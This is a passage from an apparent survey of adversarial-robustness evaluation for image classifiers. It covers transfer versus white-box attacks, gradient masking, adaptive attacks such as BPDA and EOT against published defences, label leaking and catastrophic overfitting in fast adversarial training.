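- LGV: the introduction gives a fall from 87.39% to 2.17%, but the first figure is for a standard ResNet-50 and the second for an adversarially trained ResNet-18. For two ResNet-50s, the fall is from 90.11% to 2.92%, or to 1.33% according to another of the study's tables.
- Square Attack: the summary of the first experiment gives a fall from 79.04% to 16.06%. The second figure is for 4/255, while another passage links a rate of 79% to a budget of 16/255 and twice as many queries. The apparent effect of the defence may therefore include the effect of a smaller budget.
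- ADMIX, which mixes other pictures into the image while computing the gradient: its success rate on the standard ResNet-50 at 4/255 is 77.90% in one table and 99.95% in another. The lower figure is more plausible, since the attack reached only 98.28% with four times the budget.

These discrepancies don't change the main result. In every version of the figures, transfer from standard surrogates to adversarially trained models is a few per cent.

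A gap also appears outside image classification. In *FrameShield*, Nafez, Vasei and colleagues (2025) trained a detector of unusual events in video to resist perturbations of up to 0.5/255. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random abnormal frame above a random normal one. On the TAD dataset, the AUROC was 85.1% without an attack and 77.2% under 1,000 steps of white-box PGD. Two query attacks, NES and Bandit, lowered it only to 84.2% and 83.5%. The gap was much smaller on another dataset, UCF-Crime, where white-box PGD lowered the AUROC by 1.5 points and Bandit lowered it by 0.9.

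### Whether white-box robustness predicts black-box robustness

Djilani and colleagues conclude that white-box robustness could serve as a proxy for black-box robustness. If so, developers could rank models with AutoAttack and skip the black-box tests. The evidence comes from nine models, listed here from most to least vulnerable to AutoAttack. The figures are attack success rates at 4/255, and the MI-FGSM and BASES attacks used standard surrogates.

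| Model | Defence | AutoAttack | Square Attack | MI-FGSM | BASES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Simple adversarial training | 50.53% | 20.58% | 1.28% | 2.36% |
| ResNet-50 | Simple adversarial training | 43.84% | 16.05% | 1.68% | 2.83% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | Simple adversarial training | 42.87% | 15.09% | 1.34% | 2.35% |
| ViT-S with ConvStem | Adversarial training, convolutional first layers | 34.76% | Not tabulated | 0.89% | 1.55% |
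| ConvNeXt-B | Extended adversarial training | 28.01% | 8.90% | 0.63% | 1.38% |
| Swin-B | Extended adversarial training | 27.14% | 8.71% | 0.37% | 0.96% |
| Swin-L | Extended adversarial training | 25.98% | 8.65% | 0.56% | 1.26% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Extended adversarial training | 25.95% | 8.56% | 0.49% | 1.16% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L + Swin-L | Ensemble of a robust and a standard model | 25.48% | Not tabulated | 2.03% | 4.77% |

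"Extended" here means that the developers added large-scale pretraining, heavy data augmentation and averaging of the weights.

The claim holds up best for Square Attack. On the seven models with tabulated figures, it gives the same robustness ranking as AutoAttack and succeeds 32% to 41% as often. This makes sense because Square Attack uses no surrogate model.

The success rates of transfer attacks only roughly match the pattern of AutoAttack's. MI-FGSM succeeds on 1.3% to 1.7% of images for models with simple adversarial training and on 0.4% to 0.6% for those with extended training, but within each group the models rank differently than they do under AutoAttack. ResNet-18 is the most vulnerable model to AutoAttack, yet MI-FGSM succeeds less often on it than on ResNet-50. Moving from ConvNeXt-B to ConvNeXt-L, or from Swin-B to Swin-L, lowers AutoAttack's success rate but does not consistently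 improve robustness to black-box attacks.

The trend flattens among the four models with extended training. Djilani and colleagues interpret this as diminishing returns from better defences, but the data can't establish that, because AutoAttack's success rates for these models span only about two percentage points and the transfer rates are close to zero. With 5,000 images, transfer rates of 0.37% and 0.56% differ by at most ten images. The nine models also come from only four training recipes, so much of the overall correlation reflects the difference between simple and extended adversarial training.

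### An ensemble that breaks the pattern

The last model in the table ranked second on the leaderboard and had the lowest AutoAttack success rate of the nine. But seven of the attacks that use surrogates succeeded more often against it than against any of the three models with simple adversarial training, which ranked 17th, 18th and 21st. BASES shows the largest difference, with a success rate of 4.77% on the last model and at most 2.83% on the other three. Some of the other differences are too small to mean much. For example, GHOST, which randomly rescales the surrogate's skip connections, succeeded on 1.78% of images for the ensemble and 1.69% for ResNet-50.

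Djilani and colleagues suggest that the ensemble is vulnerable because it contains a standard model and most transfer attacks use standard surrogates. A perturbation that fools the surrogate may therefore also fool that half of the ensemble. If they are right, the ensemble should no longer be at a disadvantage when the attacker switches to a robust surrogate.

### What robust surrogates change

In the last experiment, Djilani and colleagues replaced the standard WideResNet-101-2 used in single-surrogate attacks with an adversarially trained version of the same architecture. For BASES, they replaced the ten standard surrogates with robust ones, including Swin-B. Each cell below gives the success rate with standard surrogates, then with robust ones.

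| Target | MI-FGSM | LGV | BASES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 51.62% → 15.96% | 87.39% → 81.34% | 81.08% → 17.94% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 0.98% → 12.44% | 2.17% → 2.78% | 2.36% → 11.95% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.60% → 9.67% | 1.05% → 1.60% | 1.16% → 12.02% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L + Swin-L | 2.00% → 7.59% | 2.57% → 4.90% | 4.77% → 11.77% |
| Swin-L | 0.51% → 8.94% | 1.10% → 1.57% | 1.26% → 12.55% |

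Switching from standard to robust surrogates raised success rates against robust targets by about 6.5 points on average across 11 attacks, but lowered them by about 35 points against the standard ResNet-50. Gradient alignment explains at least part of this. Over 1,000 images, the gradients of robust targets aligned better with those of robust surrogates than with those of standard ones, even across very different architectures.

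BASES succeeded on Swin-L about 5% as often as AutoAttack when it used standard surrogates and 48% as often when it used robust ones. The proportions were similar on CIFAR-10, at about 3% with standard surrogates and 47% to 62% with robust ones. Much of the apparent safety of robust models against transfer attacks thus came from testing them with standard surrogates.

LGV gained little because its extra training at a high learning rate reduced the surrogate's robust accuracy to 0%. The variants that GHOST generated from the same model kept 51.54% on average. An evaluator who modifies a robust surrogate needs to check that it is still robust before running the attack.

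The results also fit the explanation for the ensemble. The ensemble became the most resistant of the four robust targets under MI-FGSM with a robust surrogate, but it was still the most vulnerable under LGV, whose surrogate had lost its robustness.

However, white-box robustness seems to be a weaker proxy for black-box robustness when the surrogates are robust. AutoAttack succeeds about twice as often on ResNet-18 as on the other three robust targets, but BASES with robust surrogates succeeds on about 12% of images for all four. MI-FGSM still distinguishes between the targets, though less sharply than AutoAttack does. BASES may have been stronger against ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L because one of the surrogates, Swin-B, shares their training recipe. A test with surrogates unrelated to any of the targets would show how much of the link between white-box and black-box robustness remains.

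### A ceiling instead of a forecast

White-box robustness still limits how often black-box attacks can succeed. If AutoAttack finds nearly all of the vulnerable images for Swin-L, no black-box attack with the same budget can succeed on many more than 26%, but the actual rate can be anywhere below that. In these experiments it ranged from 0.18% for UAP with a standard surrogate to 12.55% for BASES with robust ones, and a developer could not have predicted the rate from the white-box figure alone.

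The ceiling is only as reliable as the white-box attack. All nine models in the comparison rely at least partly on adversarial training, and Djilani and colleagues did not test mildly robust models or defences that use randomness or obscure their gradients. Some defences that obscure their gradients lose more accuracy to black-box attacks than to standard white-box ones, so the proxy could fail where a developer most needs a second test. The study also covers only one dataset and only L-infinity perturbations.

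Good black-box results are much weaker evidence of white-box robustness. Wang and Yu tested ensemble adversarial training, which adds perturbations computed in advance on other models to the training data. Their version used perturbations from a single undefended model. The table compares this method with PGD training, using the lowest accuracy under any of six transfer attacks.

| Dataset and training | Clean | Lowest under transfer | White-box PGD |
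|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ensemble | 98.65% | 88.12% | 0.00% |
| MNIST, PGD | 98.70% | 95.01% | 92.92% |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble | 87.17% | 67.41% | 11.35% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 75.30% | 55.72% | 41.16% |

On CIFAR-10, the worst transfer attack lowered each model's accuracy by just under 20 points, but white-box PGD lowered it by 76 points for the ensemble-trained model and 34 for the PGD-trained model. The transfer test was also easier for the ensemble-trained model, since the surrogates included a copy of the PGD-trained model but none trained by the ensemble method. A developer who looked only at the transfer results would have chosen the ensemble-trained model for its higher accuracy, and an attacker who obtained the weights could then have reduced that accuracy to 11%.

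## When white-box attacks fail: gradient masking and adaptive attacks

A white-box attacker can always do at least as much damage as a black-box one, but only with the right attack. The standard attacks, FGSM and PGD, follow the gradient of the loss. If a defence makes the gradient uninformative without removing the harmful perturbations, these attacks fail and the measured accuracy is high, although the model is no more robust than before. Researchers call this gradient masking. Large logits can cause it by accident, as in the model by Atzmon and colleagues, but many published defences cause it by design.

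### An early reversal

Adversarial training can produce a masked gradient. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) studied an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet against a one-step attack called Step-LL, which resembles FGSM but moves the image towards the class that the model considers least likely. The network resisted one-step attacks well. Its developers had expected it to resist black-box attackers too, because multi-step attacks transferred poorly between models.

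Tramèr and colleagues tested this by computing one-step perturbations on other networks and transferring them. The accuracies below are converted from error rates and are for a budget of 16/256.

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Inception v3 trained against Step-LL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| White-box, one step | 30.4% | 73.4% |
| One step, transferred from Inception v4 | 56.2% | 63.7% |
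| White-box, two steps | 13.7% | 41.7% |
| White-box, a random step and then one gradient step | 20.0% | 35.2% |

The white-box one-step attack did more damage than the transferred attack on the ordinary network but less on the adversarially trained one, even though the transferred attack did not use that network's weights.

A model trained against an attack can reduce its loss either by learning to classify the perturbed images correctly or by changing its gradient so that the attack produces harmless perturbations. A one-step attack uses the gradient only at the original image, so distorting the loss close to that image is enough to weaken the attack. On the ordinary network, the one-step attack Step-LL reached 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack found, but on the trained network it reached only 7%. The trained network's gradient was longer on average than the ordinary network's, so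 it had not vanished, but it pointed in a poor direction for the attack.

The last two rows of the table confirm this. An attack that used half its allowed perturbation on a random step and the other half on one gradient step caused more errors in the trained network than an attack with two gradient steps. A random first step was therefore more useful than a first step along the gradient at the original image.

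To prevent this, Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which uses perturbations from other, fixed models. The model in training cannot weaken these perturbations. On Inception v3, the method raised the lowest accuracy under a set of transferred attacks from 59.2% to about 66%. It did not protect against multi-step white-box attacks, as Wang and Yu also found when they later tested it.

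### Defences that break the gradient by design

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers of all nine argued that their methods resisted white-box attacks, but none offered a proof. Seven of the nine relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning masking that follows from how the defence works. It comes in three forms:

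- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because some step of the computation is not differentiable. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 with ten levels. A small change to the value usually leaves the row as it was, and occasionally flips a digit, so the slope is either zero or undefined.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defence is random. One defence resizes each image by a random amount and pads it at random before classifying it. A gradient computed for one size and position may be useless for the next.
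- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence feeds its output back into itself many times. The gradient is then a product of many factors. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 to about 13,800.

### Getting a usable gradient back

Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to attack defences that rely on shattered gradients. The attacker runs the defended model unchanged to get its prediction, but when computing the gradient, replaces the step that breaks it with a similar differentiable function. Many defences clean up an image before classifying it, and the cleaned image is close to the original. For these, the simplest replacement is a function that returns its input unchanged, which has a slope of 1.

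A defence for the three-value classifier from earlier, with the score s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 0.5, could round every input value to the nearest tenth. The input (0.6, 0.3, 0.4) still scores 0.2 and belongs to class A. Rounding is flat between its jumps, so the computed gradient is zero and PGD does not change the input. With BPDA, the attacker treats the slope of the rounding as 1 and recovers the gradient (2, −3, 1). Moving each value by 0.06 against the sign of its gradient component gives (0.54, 0.36, 0.34), which the defence rounds to (0.5, 0.4, 0.3). The score is now −0.4, and the classifier predicts B.

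The attacker has to keep the real defence in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the replacement in both the forward and backward passes, the attack became much weaker or failed. BPDA also needs a replacement that closely approximates the non-differentiable step, so it does not work for every such function.

For randomness, the remedy is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws:

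∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1 ÷ k) · Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x)), with the sum over i = 1, …, k

Each tᵢ is one draw of the defence's random transformation. Suppose the average slope for a pixel is 0.1, and the defence adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each measurement of it. A single draw gives the right sign 54% of the time, an average of 100 draws 84%, and an average of 400 draws 98%.

When a loop in the defence makes gradients vanish or explode, the attacker can sometimes avoid differentiating through it. If the defence moves every image to the nearest one in some set, such as the images that a generator network can produce, the attacker can limit the search to that set. The defence should leave those images unchanged, so the attacker no longer needs its gradient.

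These methods defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. The table compares some of the original figures with the new ones, mostly at an L-infinity budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). The row for input transformations uses a small L2 budget.

| Defence | Dataset | Original accuracy under attack | New accuracy | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% | BPDA |
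| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% | BPDA |
| Input transformations, such as rebuilding the image from clean patches | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% | BPDA and EOT |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% | EOT |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards more probable ones | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | BPDA |

The developers of the random resizing defense had dismissed as computationally impossible an attack that accounts for many random choices at once. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack, and counted it as successful on an image only if the model misclassified that image in all ten runs.

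Defense-GAN, which projects images onto a generator's outputs, was the one defence that the attacks broke only partly, and it kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. The two defences that did not rely on masked gradients both used adversarial training. One of them, the method of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept only 30%, so adding the encoding made adversarial training less effective. Its developers had trained the model against an attack that could not follow the gradient properly, and the model did not learn to resist a stronger one.

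### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a masked gradient:

- One-step attacks do more damage than multi-step attacks.
- Black-box attacks do more damage than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds successful perturbations where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not increase the success rate.

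None of these signs should appear if the white-box attack searches well. The original thermometer encoding paper had already reported the second one: its adversarially trained model kept 80% accuracy under the paper's white-box attack but only 67% under perturbations transferred from another model.

These signs can indicate gradient masking, but their absence does not rule it out. A white-box attack that does more damage than a black-box one may still be far from the best possible attack. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of signs might not cover every case, yet several later papers cited the absence of these signs as evidence that their defence did not mask gradients.

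*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents Parametric Noise Injection as a counterexample. This method adds random noise inside a network and learns how much to add during adversarial training. Its developers had reported that it showed none of the five signs of gradient obfuscation. Popovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked both versions with perturbations of up to 4/255.

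| Model | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | PGD with EOT, 25 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 78.12% | 61.72% | 50.94% | Not needed |
| With noise on the weights | 82.02% | 71.24% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

The noise seemed to add almost ten points of robust accuracy. Once the attack averaged over the noise, the noisy model was more than six points less robust than the model without noise. The same happened with every version of the noise tested on this network, and to a lesser degree on an attention-based one.

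The noise weakened PGD, but PGD still did more damage than FGSM, as it should, so the first warning sign was absent. The checklist is better at catching defences that stop gradient attacks completely than ones that weaken them by ten points, and a ten-point gain is enough to make a defence look like an advance. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the checks, but note that even this would not catch every case.

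### Attacks designed for one defence

BPDA and EOT are tools for building adaptive attacks. An evaluator designs an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works, and only the threat model limits what the attack may do. If the developers then change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack, because the old one was designed for the earlier version.

By 2020, nearly all new defences were tested with adaptive attacks, up from almost none in 2017 and a third in 2018, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 recent defences from leading conferences, almost all of them already tested this way, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one without needing new techniques. The original evaluators had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without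 adapting it to their own defence.

One of the 13, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients deliberately. In each layer, it keeps only the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps between plateaus, and the gradient on one plateau is a poor guide to the loss on the next. Its developers reported 50.0% accuracy at 8/255 for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. They tested it with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with transfer attacks, but not with any query attack.

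Tramèr and colleagues estimated the overall slope around each image from 20,000 random perturbations, which smooths out the jumps. After 100 attack steps, accuracy was 0.16%. A similar network with adversarial training but without this defence would have kept a much higher accuracy, so here too the defence had undone the benefit of the training.

Other defences seemed robust because the attacks used to test them optimised the wrong objective. A detector called The Odds are Odd rejects an image if random noise changes its logits more than usual. It easily detects standard attacks, because PGD makes the model unusually confident in the wrong class, and attacks that look for the smallest perturbation stop so close to the decision boundary that noise flips the prediction. The developers also tried PGD with EOT, which still produced overconfident predictions, and they reported a detection rate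 of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a normal image from another class and searched for a perturbation that gave the attacked image the same logits. With EOT added, this attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught none of the images.

A third defence had one adversarially trained detector per class and predicted the class whose detector gave the highest score. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected it to withstand their attacks, since it was simple and its developers had designed an adaptive attack for it. That attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes, but it could do so by raising all the scores equally, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn, using a loss that compared its score with the others, and reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%.

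Details of the code also weakened attacks. The developers of one detector wrote their own version of PGD and deliberately left out the sign function, so the steps were tiny whenever the model was confident. Another defence passed its logits through log(exp(z)), which should return z unchanged but made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing that operation was enough to break the defence.

### Cleaning images with diffusion models

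Diffusion-based purification combines several of these obstacles. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise in small steps, which allows it to produce realistic images. The defence adds random noise to the input to mask any adversarial perturbation, uses the diffusion model to remove the noise, and classifies the result. The attacker has to compute a gradient through dozens of denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory, and average it over random draws of the noise.

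The developers of DiffPure, the best-known version, evaluated it with the adjoint method, which saves memory by approximating the gradient. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned this method because its result depends on the numerical solver used. *ADBM* (2024) found two replacements inadequate as well, because one still approximated the gradient and the other computed it in full but used too few steps or random draws. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) combined exact gradients with EOT and concluded that DiffPure and a similar defence, GDMP, were weaker than their developers had claimed. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argued that averaging over all the noise can mislead an attack, and instead concentrated on the purifications that are easiest to fool.

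In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in the earlier implementations of exact gradients. In some, rounding probably caused the backward pass to run the denoising network at slightly different time steps from the forward pass. They corrected the errors and attacked both defences on 256 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255.

| Defence | How a success counts | Accuracy in an earlier evaluation | Accuracy with corrected gradients |
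|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | One purification of the final image fails | 62.11% | 48.05% |
| DiffPure | Any of 10 purifications fails | 36.91% | 17.19% |
| GDMP | One purification of the final image fails | 24.53% | 19.53% |
| GDMP | Any of 10 purifications fails | 31.05% | 7.03% |

The second way of counting makes the defence look much less robust. Suppose the model misclassifies a perturbed image in 15% of purifications. A single purification gives the correct class 85% of the time, but the chance that all ten do is about 20%. Counting any failure makes sense if an attacker can keep resubmitting the same image. Athalye and colleagues used the opposite rule, under which all ten runs had to fail, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

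Kassis and colleagues also tested a majority vote over ten purifications, where DiffPure had 39.45% accuracy under attack and GDMP had 16.80%. Gradient quality matters under this rule too. An attack that used BPDA to skip the gradient of the purification step left DiffPure with 72.27% accuracy, almost 33 points more.

Kassis and colleagues conclude that DiffHammer's selective approach is unnecessary once the gradients are right. The majority-vote results support this, since DiffHammer beat DiffPure on only three more images out of 256 than their attack did, and it did worse on GDMP. But when any failure counted, DiffHammer left DiffPure with 10.16% accuracy instead of 17.19%, a difference of 18 images. Kassis and colleagues attribute differences of this kind to chance, which is less convincing for 18 images than for three. An evaluator who wants the tightest upper bound on robust accuracy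 would run both attacks.

The largest correction was to MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising. The guidance is a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate a gradient, which standard software does not do by default. The developers' attack therefore had no meaningful gradient to follow, and they reported 92.67% robust accuracy, whereas Kassis and colleagues measured 2.73%.

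That figure exaggerates the fall, because an attack counted as successful if any of 128 purifications failed. An image that the model misclassifies 3% of the time has only a 2% chance of surviving that test. The majority vote over 128 purifications gave 25.78%, which is fairer to compare with the original claim but still 67 points below it.

### The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence

"Ensemble everything everywhere" (2024) appeared to offer high robustness without adversarial training. Its method makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, takes predictions from several layers of the network, and combines them with a function called CrossMax. CrossMax adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class dominates, then uses the third-highest score for each class. The paper claimed robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. It also showed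 that attacks on the model produced recognisable features of the target class, as they do on adversarially trained models, which suggested that the model's gradients were meaningful.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its published code. The defence's developers had not released the larger models behind some of their best results. The table below starts with PGD, and each later row adds something to the attack in the row above. The accuracies are averages over ten runs on 100 test images.

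| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbation computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more random draws and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The biggest improvement on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a simple average, computing the perturbation on that version, and applying it to the real defence. This is a transfer attack, but it needs white-box access because the surrogate is the target with one component changed. The two models share every weight, so the perturbation transfers far better than it would from a separately trained copy.

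Two existing tests would have revealed the problem earlier. The first plots the loss around an image. These plots showed sharp spikes, most of which disappeared when Zhang and colleagues held the random choices constant. The second, by Zimmermann and colleagues, checks the attack instead of the defence. The evaluator retrains the last layer so that every image has a misclassified neighbour within the budget, then runs the attack on the modified model. A sound attack should succeed on every image, but the original attack succeeded on only 60%.

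Interpretable gradients are poor evidence of robustness. Robust models often have them, but a model can have them and still lose almost all its accuracy to an adaptive attack.

### When a model has no gradient to follow

Some models were not designed to have useful gradients. Fuzzy ARTMAP, a neural network from 1992, learns from each example once and stores what it learns as a set of categories, each assigned to one class. It puts a new input in the category with the highest score and predicts that category's class. This selection is not differentiable, so an evaluator might use transfer attacks instead of gradient-based ones.

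Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP*, instead built a white-box loss that follows the competition between categories. If Tⱼ is the score of category j, the probability of class c is

p_c = Σ e^(Tⱼ/τ) ÷ Σ e^(Tₖ/τ)

The numerator sums over the categories of class c, and the denominator over all categories. PGD maximises −log p_y, but the network itself still predicts by winner-take-all.

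The temperature τ determines how closely this imitates the real competition. Suppose class A has two categories with scores of 0.90 and 0.80, and class B has one with 0.89. The 0.80 category doesn't affect the prediction, and with τ = 0.01 it contributes almost nothing to class A's probability of 73%. With τ = 0.1, it contributes more than a quarter of class A's probability of 60%, so the attack wastes effort on it. On USPS, a set of handwritten digits, lowering τ from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the success rate at a budget of 0.2 from 54.1% to 93.8%.

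The table gives success rates on undefended networks at a budget of 0.35, counting only images the network classified correctly before the attack. EMNIST-Letters is a dataset of handwritten letters.

| Attack | USPS | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | EMNIST-Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box PGD with the fitted loss | 100% | 89% | 100% | 96% |
| Transfer from a small convolutional network | 97% | 18% | 41% | 12% |
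| Transfer from a surrogate trained to have a smoother loss | 98% | 19% | 84% | 26% |
| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 64% | 28% | 61% | 80% |

An evaluator who relied on transfer from the convolutional network would have considered the EMNIST-Letters model safe on 88% of images, but the fitted attack broke 96%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, would have exposed most of that weakness but missed most of the weakness on MNIST. Because the perturbation budget is large, these rates are more useful for comparing the attacks than for predicting how the network would behave under small perturbations.

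Transfer attacks also made a failed defence look successful. Cairns and colleagues trained a network on USPS using perturbations they had computed in advance against an earlier version of it. Average accuracy across budgets rose from 48.4% to 63.8% under transfer attacks, but fell from 21.7% to 12.6% under the fitted white-box attack. Training had changed the network, so the perturbations no longer matched its weaknesses.

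Cairns and colleagues cite a version of the warning-sign checklist as evidence that their results do not come from gradient masking. But they ran it only on undefended networks, and Popovic and colleagues' counterexample shows that passing it on the defended networks would not rule out gradient masking either. The high success rates on undefended networks are better evidence than the checklist that the attack works on those networks.

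### Skill and the stopping problem

Adaptive evaluation has no fixed procedure, so the result depends on who carries it out and arguably measures their skill as much as the model's robustness. Two teams with the same access can report very different accuracies for the same defence, and developers who attack their own work may stop too early. The process also has no natural end, as the history of DiffPure shows.

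However, the evaluator's skill matters less once an attack succeeds, because anyone can check the perturbed images. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found a bug in the first version of Zhang and colleagues' evaluation that allowed perturbations up to ten times larger than the budget. The corrected attack still reduced accuracy to between 11% and 14%. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the perturbed images and using a separate program to check the size of the perturbations and the model's predictions.

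A fixed set of attacks would make evaluations more uniform but not more accurate. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. AutoAttack only partly succeeded on two of the defences that they broke completely, and it cannot be applied directly to detectors. They concluded in 2020 that no automated tool could evaluate robustness comprehensively. Their argument is strongest against tools that run the same attacks on every model, and weaker against an AI system that can read a defence's code and design an attack for it, as human evaluators do.

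An evaluator can also give reasons for ending the search for a stronger attack. After reducing the class-detector defence's accuracy to 37%, Tramèr and colleagues doubled the number of steps and used ten restarts, which lowered accuracy by one more percentage point. They also argued that the defence was simple and showed no sign of masked gradients. In Zimmermann's test, the evaluator knows in advance that every image has a successful perturbation, so the result does not depend on the defence's true robustness. An attack that fails this test is too weak, but one that passes may still fail on the real model.

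Some defences hold up under further testing. Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate the claims made for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, while masked defences in the same study lost 30 points or more. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts adversarial training among the few defences that withstand adaptive attacks, but notes that it scales poorly to large models, lowers clean accuracy and does not carry over to other threat models.

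Only a certificate can rule out every attack on a given image, up to some size of perturbation. The certificates available for larger models mostly come from randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. They require a lot of computation, and the perturbations they rule out are usually smaller than the ones people fail to notice. For larger perturbations, developers still have to rely on determined attempts to break the model.

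## Defences trained on one attack and tested on another

Developers who train a model against an attack often test it with the same attack, which can overstate the model's robustness in two ways. The attack may no longer find perturbations that still exist within the budget, so a stronger attack would find them and give a lower figure. Or the figure may be right for that budget, but the model may fail on changes outside it, such as large changes to a few pixels.

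### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet with FGSM perturbations. The network correctly classified 76.6% of clean images, but 88.7% of images that FGSM had perturbed by up to 8/255. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so the perturbations were making the images easier for the network to classify.

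Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, and its single step produces a simple pattern that depends on that label. A network trained on such patterns can learn to infer the label from them. A label has leaked if the network classifies the perturbed image correctly when the attack used the true label, but not when the attack didn't use it.

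The effect disappeared when they trained and tested with Step-LL, a one-step attack that aims at the least likely class and so doesn't need the true label. Accuracy at 8/255 was 73.4%, below the clean accuracy of 77.3%, but this still greatly overstated robustness. A network trained on Step-LL kept only 3.0% accuracy under a multi-step version of the attack, hardly more than the 1.8% of an ordinary network.

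Accuracy above the clean figure therefore proves that a test is faulty, but a faulty test can also give accuracy below it. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM, and found that it leaked 79 labels in 10,000. Nobody had noticed, because the attack caused many more errors than the leaking prevented.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Training with N-step PGD takes roughly N times as long as ordinary training, so developers have kept trying to make FGSM training work. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) used FGSM to train CIFAR-10 networks against perturbations of up to 8/255, then tested them with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts.

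| Training attack | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

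The networks that ended at 0% had been fairly robust earlier in training, then suddenly stopped being so. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports one such run. Around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who monitored only FGSM accuracy would have thought robustness had nearly doubled.

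FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether it was by computing the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. The cosine was 0.95 before the collapse and 0.05 after it. Suppose that raising a pixel value by 3/255 would increase the loss from 1 to 3, but raising it by 8/255 would reduce the loss to 0.5. With a budget of 8/255, FGSM makes the full change and ends at a lower loss than it started with, while PGD with small steps would stay near the peak. Tramèr and colleagues found the same kind of masking in the network trained on Step-LL. Once it occurs, training no longer makes the network resist harmful perturbations.

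This can happen even in a network with a single layer of four filters. In one such network, one filter became an edge detector that amplified small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71.

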